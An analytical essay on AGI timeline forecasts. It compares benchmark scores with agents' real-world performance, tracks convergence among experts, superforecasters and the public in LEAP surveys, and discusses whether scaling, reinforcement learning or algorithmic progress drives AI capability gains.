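Epoch AI found little difference between people with short and long timelines, possibly because not everyone who expects a long wait thinks benchmarks will improve slowly. Some, such as Ege Erdil, think high scores reveal less about how close AGI is. The AI Futures Project notes that its respondents' accuracy on benchmarks would "naively" suggest that human-level AI is on track for 2030. The inference is naive because nobody has tested whether the predicted benchmark scores would mean human-level AI is near. In the 2022 tournament, short-range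 accuracy also had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks.

Benchmarks also leave out much of what makes real work hard. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Witkin stresses in *Against the METR graph* that they don't require the model to work with other agents and rarely penalize mistakes. Lee observes that in an office, it may be unclear what needs doing, and colleagues may disagree about whether it was done well. AI performance was substantially lower when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. Newsroom America reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations in its November tests, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

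Records from inside AI companies show how far agents can fall short of their benchmark results when doing real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own. In October 2026, they completed an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models. Naam calculates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, even after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Google's figure is about nine minutes. Benchmarks would predict a figure about 33 times as high as OpenAI's, whereas METR had expected a gap of up to tenfold.

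The usual reply is that a fixed gap would only delay AGI. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings, which would take 18 months at METR's latest pace. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from different starting levels. Revenue also suggests that progress isn't confined to benchmarks, since customers have little reason to pay for high test scores alone. Naam responds that the gap is widening, because real-world performance is improving more slowly than benchmark performance.

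OpenAI's figures support both sides. Between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. Fitting a curve like METR's through the midpoint of each range gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October, a doubling every five months. But the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These are rough estimates, especially at 80%, where the curve extends to tasks much shorter than any in the data.

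The difference matters for any job where someone has to rely on the result. OpenAI's agents would reach eight-hour tasks in about two years if the 80% horizon now doubled every five months, but would need seven to eight years if it kept growing at its own recent pace.

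## Has the split between the two camps narrowed?

The two camps have moved closer on dates, but there is little sign that they agree more on whether scaling is enough. For example, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced in November 2026 that he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, yet he still thinks today's models lack basic abilities to learn.

The split could narrow in three ways. The averages of different groups could converge, as when superforecasters move towards AI experts. Members of one group could disagree less with each other, even if their average stays the same. Or the camps could start to mean the same thing by "scaling", which would remove part of the disagreement without changing anybody's forecast. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, two groups whose average forecasts for AGI are 2040 and 2050 could both move to 2045 while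 the forecasts within each group spread decades apart.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public

The best evidence on groups comes from LEAP's repeated question about AI's impact by 2040. The question uses a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 (the century), agriculture at level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10 (the epoch).

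Each panelist divides 100% probability among the levels that AI might reach. The expected level is the average of those levels, weighted by their probabilities. Someone who gives 30% to level 7, 50% to level 8 and 20% to level 9 has an expected level of 7.9. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these averages for panelists who answered both times.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
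|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17. But the gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81, and the gap between superforecasters and the public doubled, from 0.32 to 0.64. In 2025 the superforecasters were about midway between the other two groups, and nine months later they were close to the experts. The full forecasts of experts and superforecasters are also similar. Experts give AI a 24% chance of reaching level 9 and 11% of reaching level 10, while superforecasters give 23% and 8.5%.

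These averages treat every step on the scale as equal, though the step from agriculture to the rise of humans is arguably much larger than the step from credit cards to electricity. If level 10 counted for more, the remaining gap between experts and superforecasters would look wider, because experts give that level more weight.

Forecasts of AGI's arrival also suggest that superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than experts do. In the 2022 tournament, on a question much like Metaculus's, their median date was 14 years later than the experts'. In spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters gave 2047, three years earlier than its experts. The definitions of AGI differ, but both groups answered the same question each time, so the gaps between them are easier to compare than the dates. However, the experts were different people, and many of LEAP's don't build AI, so a panel of AI researchers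 might still expect AGI sooner than the superforecasters do.

Superforecasters underestimated AI's progress by more than the other group did in the 2022 tournament, so they had more reason to change their forecasts. The convergence may reflect only this larger correction.

None of this measures opinion about the path to AGI. Two panelists could both choose level 9 even if one expects larger language models to transform society by 2040 and the other expects a completely new kind of network to do it. Each group also includes both believers in scaling and doubters, so the groups don't match the two camps.

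### Do experts disagree with one another less?

Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Statisticians separate the two with a standard identity:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' central estimates

Suppose three experts predict a benchmark score, with central estimates of 20%, 40% and 60%. The variance of those estimates is about 267. If each expert's own uncertainty has a standard deviation of about 16 points, its variance is also about 267, so disagreement between the experts accounts for half of the total variance.

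If the central estimates then move to 30%, 40% and 50%, their variance falls to 67 and disagreement makes up a fifth of the total. But the share also falls to a fifth if the experts keep their original estimates and each becomes twice as unsure. A drop in the share would therefore show that experts had come together only if the variance of their central estimates also fell.

The published split covers LEAP's early waves, so it gives a starting point but not a trend. There is a hint of a trend in the answers to the repeated impact question. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. The most common choice among superforecasters moved up a level, from "technology of the decade" (38%) to "technology of the century" (43%).

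More people now agree on the most likely level, but that is a crude measure of agreement. An expert who moves from 41% on level 7 and 40% on level 8 to the reverse has changed her top choice but barely changed her forecast. Most panelists (74%) stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than a level. The group drew together if those who fell had started high and those who rose had started low, and it spread out if the reverse was true. Its average would be the same in both cases.

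The Metaculus forecast for general AI narrowed sharply over the past year, but it has the same limitation. Its width reflects both disagreement between users and each user's own uncertainty, so users may agree more than they did, or each may have become more confident.

### Patel's change of mind

Patel's views have shifted unusually far for a well-known commentator. In 2025 he gave AGI a 60% chance by 2040, according to the Limitless Podcast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he recalls that early in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. He expects it to be at least as good as the best experts in every field soon after that, by 2030 and plausibly as early as 2027. This is a bigger change from his 2025 forecast than the difference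 in dates, because the new forecast is for something harder than AGI.

Progress in mathematics did much to persuade Patel. AI models solve precisely stated problems by combining great persistence with knowledge from many fields. He thinks this combination is even more useful in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand why a result is true, whereas an AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training more efficient. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

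He also cites evidence from inside the companies. METR staff spent three months at Anthropic and concluded that its progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the speedup probably came from using AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

Patel's view of the path to AGI has changed much less. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor, and that current models are worse than people at almost everything. He expects AI researchers to supply what is missing by making as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6.

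In terms of the two-route formula from earlier, Patel has raised B, the chance that somebody finds the missing idea in time and turns it into AGI. The forecaster in that example gave scaling a 25% chance of being enough and AGI a 50% chance by 2035. If she now thinks AI will do much of the searching and doubles B from 0.4 to 0.8, the total becomes:

0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 80%

Her predicted date for AGI moves much earlier, though her doubts about scaling stay the same. Scott Alexander made a similar argument about AI speeding up the search, but Patel gives it far more weight.

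### Why other researchers haven't followed him

Nathan Lambert, who writes about training language models, accepts much of Patel's evidence but doubts the conclusion. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he expects models to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run thousands of chips together. That would make experiments much easier, but he doesn't think it would make the models "dramatically different in nature". If he is right, AI will quickly improve the current kind of model but may never find a different kind to replace it.

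Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also expect rapid progress. Kapoor and Narayanan are best known for the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that institutions will slow AI's effects. In a November statement with Bommasani, they take seriously the possibility of AI automating AI research. But *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results a computer can check and open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that frontier agents wrote. These tests address Patel's argument more directly than mathematics does, though they cover only the agents available at the time.

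Their position seems to have shifted more in emphasis than in substance. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), published in November 2025, set out the views Kapoor and co-authors shared with the *AI 2027* forecasters, and already called for preventing AI from improving itself without monitoring. By July 2026 Narayanan was telling a machine-learning conference that the "normal technology" framework held unless something like self-improvement broke it, according to AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). The November announcement makes measuring progress towards self-improvement a research priority. None of this includes a date for AGI or an opinion on whether scaling is enough, so it narrows the disagreement about how fast AI will improve but not the one about whether scaling alone will produce AGI.

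Ege Erdil has a late median date for full automation, 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. He and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about what Erdil calls a software-only singularity, in which AI keeps making better AI on a fixed pool of chips, perhaps fitting ten years of progress into six months. Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance within three years, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

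That is closer than their reputations would suggest, and Patel had expected more disagreement. Erdil may have moved a little. In April 2025 he gave about a 10% chance to a tenfold speed-up in algorithmic progress within a decade. He now gives a similar or higher probability to a comparable event in less than a third of that time. The two events differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests a shift in the same direction as the other changes.

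Their disagreement also doesn't match the usual picture of the camps. Erdil puts more weight on computing power, but he expects a longer wait because he doubts that better algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips and fresh data. Kokotajlo puts more weight on new ideas, but he expects a shorter wait because he thinks automated research will make weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data "melt away".

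### Dates from Google DeepMind

Demis Hassabis has moved his forecast for AGI about a year earlier. In mid-2026 he said it would come "maybe 2030, plus or minus a year", according to Faster, Please!'s *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*. In October, The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reported that he expected it within two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is a demanding definition.

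His January remark that AGI may need another breakthrough or two is compatible with both dates. It also makes him hard to place in either camp, because he doubts that today's methods are enough but still expects AGI sooner than almost every group of surveyed experts does.

His co-founder Shane Legg gave "minimal AGI" a 65% chance before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg told Patel in October 2023 that AGI had a 50% chance by 2028, so his estimate has risen by about 15 percentage points in three years, while many others moved their dates by a decade or more. Legg also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* with 13 others, which predicts that AGI will need some further evolution of the current paradigm but not a new one. "Minimal AGI" is a lower bar than beating top professionals in every desk job, which probably explains much of the gap between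 Legg's date and LEAP's.

Many of the timeline revisions in autumn 2026 had a common cause. TheZvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists Patel, the AI Futures Project and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano among those who revised their timelines after METR's report on Anthropic. Several revisions prompted by one report are much weaker evidence than the same revisions made independently. TheZvi also thinks they should have come sooner, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been publishing similar information about their own progress for months.

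Even within this group, people's timelines refer to different milestones. TheZvi distinguishes an AI that can fully automate AI research from one that can do every digital task, and gives the first a slightly less than 50% chance of arriving in 2027. The AI Futures Project puts that chance above 50%. LEAP's definition of AGI differs from both milestones and also includes a limit on cost.

### Researchers who still think something is missing

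The best-known doubters stated their views in late 2025. Ilya Sutskever predicted that a system that learns as well as a person would take 5 to 20 years. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and Transformer quotes him as saying it was now time for research again, "just with big computers". Lambert thinks Sutskever was early. Coding agents have since made it much easier to try out ideas, so a good idea now matters more than the skill to program it.

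Yann LeCun said before leaving Meta in 2025 that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs". Transformer places him and Sutskever among several leading figures who consider scaling a dead end. Some believe the structure of a language model prevents it from representing the world as people do, while others blame the way developers train it. A new training method on a familiar network could satisfy the second group, and many people would count that as scaling in the broad sense.

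Richard Sutton told Patel in September 2025 that language models were a dead end, because they learn to imitate people instead of learning from the results of their own actions. He does not object to using more computing power. His essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which supporters of scaling often cite, argues that general methods that use a lot of computing power usually beat attempts to copy human thinking.

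Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He listed continual learning and the ability to use a computer among the things models lacked, and thought the problems were hard but solvable. Of these four, he was the closest to the believers in broad scaling. His ten-year estimate falls within Sutskever's range, so the two agreed more on timing than on what was missing.

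Sutskever and LeCun have both started companies to pursue alternatives. This shows that they mean what they say, but it also gives them a financial interest in scaling falling short. Sam Altman has the opposite interest. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, he said at Stanford that betting against the scaling of language models felt "quite misguided" and that some critics had tied their identity to a position. He also said that language models "seem much worse than people" at very long tasks that need good judgment. LeCun could agree with that, but he and Altman differ over whether more scaling will fix it.

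### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

Gary Marcus has turned some of his doubts into a bet that a panel of judges can settle. In December 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, published *Where will AI be at the end of 2027? A bet*. It lists ten tasks for AI, including following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, mastering a new video game within hours, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and translating published proofs into a form that a computer can check.

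If AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Judged purely as a gamble, the bet is worth taking for Brundage only if his chance of winning is above:

20,000 / (20,000 + 2,000) ≈ 91%

Marcus would break even on the bet if there were only a 9% chance that AI will fall short, so we can infer little about how confident he was from his accepting the terms. Brundage was either very confident or happy to pay for a public test.

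Some tasks look close to done, since in 2026 models mastered unfamiliar puzzle games and wrote computer-checked proofs of famous conjectures. The hardest three are Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays and Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries. Brundage can miss only two tasks, so he needs AI to do at least one of these three, even if it does everything else. The judges will also have to decide what "caliber" means.

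The bet is about what AI can do by a certain date, so it can't settle whether scaling alone will produce AGI. Marcus has long favored combining neural networks with symbolic programs. If he loses to a system that uses a language model and a symbolic proof checker, he can say it was the kind of system he recommended. He could also win because AI can't write a great screenplay by 2027, and a larger model might then write one in 2028.

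### How reinforcement learning changed the argument

Once developers shifted from larger pre-training runs to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, a model could improve greatly without getting better at predicting text.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, includes figures that show this. The article discusses whether companies could use pre-training loss to limit how fast they advance, and explains that this loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives his numbers for four OpenAI models in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (IT之家, 2026). The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

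| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than the other models and scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o. But o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. The effect was smaller among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

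Skeptics of scaling can say they predicted this, since better pre-training brought a modest gain and the larger one needed a different kind of training. Believers can answer that o1 and o3 are still transformers trained on text, and that reinforcement learning also improves with more computing power, so companies just found a second thing to scale. The table fits both accounts, and it omits what each model cost to train, so it can't show which method gives more improvement for the money.

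The same figures weaken one of Patel's arguments. A critic, Cindy Wu, objected that an automated researcher can improve results on a metric only after someone has chosen a good one, and that choosing it is most of the work. Patel replied partly that pre-training loss is an excellent target because it is so easy to verify. But an automated researcher that pursued only that target would have chosen GPT-4.5 over o3. Patel also suggested other tests, such as how fast a model masters a new video game, which would be harder to pass through better text prediction alone.

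Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, doesn't think the meaning of scaling has changed. He says his list of what matters has been the same since 2017 (TheZvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*). The list includes computing power, the amount and quality of data, the length of training and "an objective function that scales", meaning a goal that keeps producing improvement as training grows. Reinforcement learning can supply such a goal, so for Amodei it was always part of scaling. Quite a few of the doubters' proposals would also count as scaling under a list that broad. Sutton's learning from experience might be one, though Amodei told Patel that this kind of learning probably didn't matter.

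Reinforcement learning may also take a lot of computing to scale. Ord estimated in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), from OpenAI's charts for o1, that matching the improvement from 100 times as much computing at the time of use takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Developers could manage the first increases because they started from very little. A tenfold increase adds only 9% to total training compute if reinforcement learning starts at 1% of it, but makes the total 5.5 times as large if it starts at half.

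Doubters can take Ord's estimate as a sign that the second kind of scaling will also reach a limit. Believers can reply that the estimate describes only one early model, and that companies have had two years to make the method more efficient.

### Are the gains from computing power or from ideas?

Kaplan also wrote that most of the recent growth in capabilities has come from algorithmic progress. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites an Anthropic co-founder's clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there pointed out that the largest models could still exceed 10^26 operations.

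*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after. A company that kept its training runs the same size would still get the effect of a 36-fold increase in compute after two years.

Researchers often combine the two sources of progress into "effective compute":

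effective compute = operations used × algorithmic efficiency

If training runs grow fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold, effective compute grows 24-fold, and algorithms account for a little over half of that growth on a logarithmic scale. If the runs stay the same size, effective compute still grows sixfold, all of it from algorithms.

This seems to support people who said that ideas matter more than size. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said much of the recent gain came from better algorithms and not just from more computing power. He also said progress could speed up even without much larger training runs, as AI takes over more of the research.

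But "algorithmic progress" mostly means improvements far smaller than a new paradigm. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared training data and model architectures from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better architectures did. The data had improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and found better ways to generate synthetic text. A believer in broad scaling would expect this steady work to continue. LeCun and Sutton are calling for a new paradigm, and a sixfold yearly gain from better filtering and training doesn't show that they are right.

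Researchers also can't cleanly separate the contribution of better algorithms from that of larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example about "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of a network at a time. In the example, the design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25. If a company adopts the design and then moves from the small run to the large one, the algorithm seems to have contributed a factor of 1.1. If it enlarges the run first, the algorithm seems to have contributed a factor of 4. The final model and the 400,000-fold total gain are the same either way.

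Kaplan himself still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to find and test better algorithms. Someone who thinks compute matters because it makes experiments possible would run much the same laboratory as someone who thinks ideas matter but need large experiments. They could disagree about scaling for years without disagreeing about a practical decision.

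Redefining "scaling" to include reinforcement learning doesn't bring LeCun and Altman any closer to agreement. LeCun thinks the field should build on something other than language models. Altman grants that models of the physical world matter for robotics, but he would keep investing in scaling language models.
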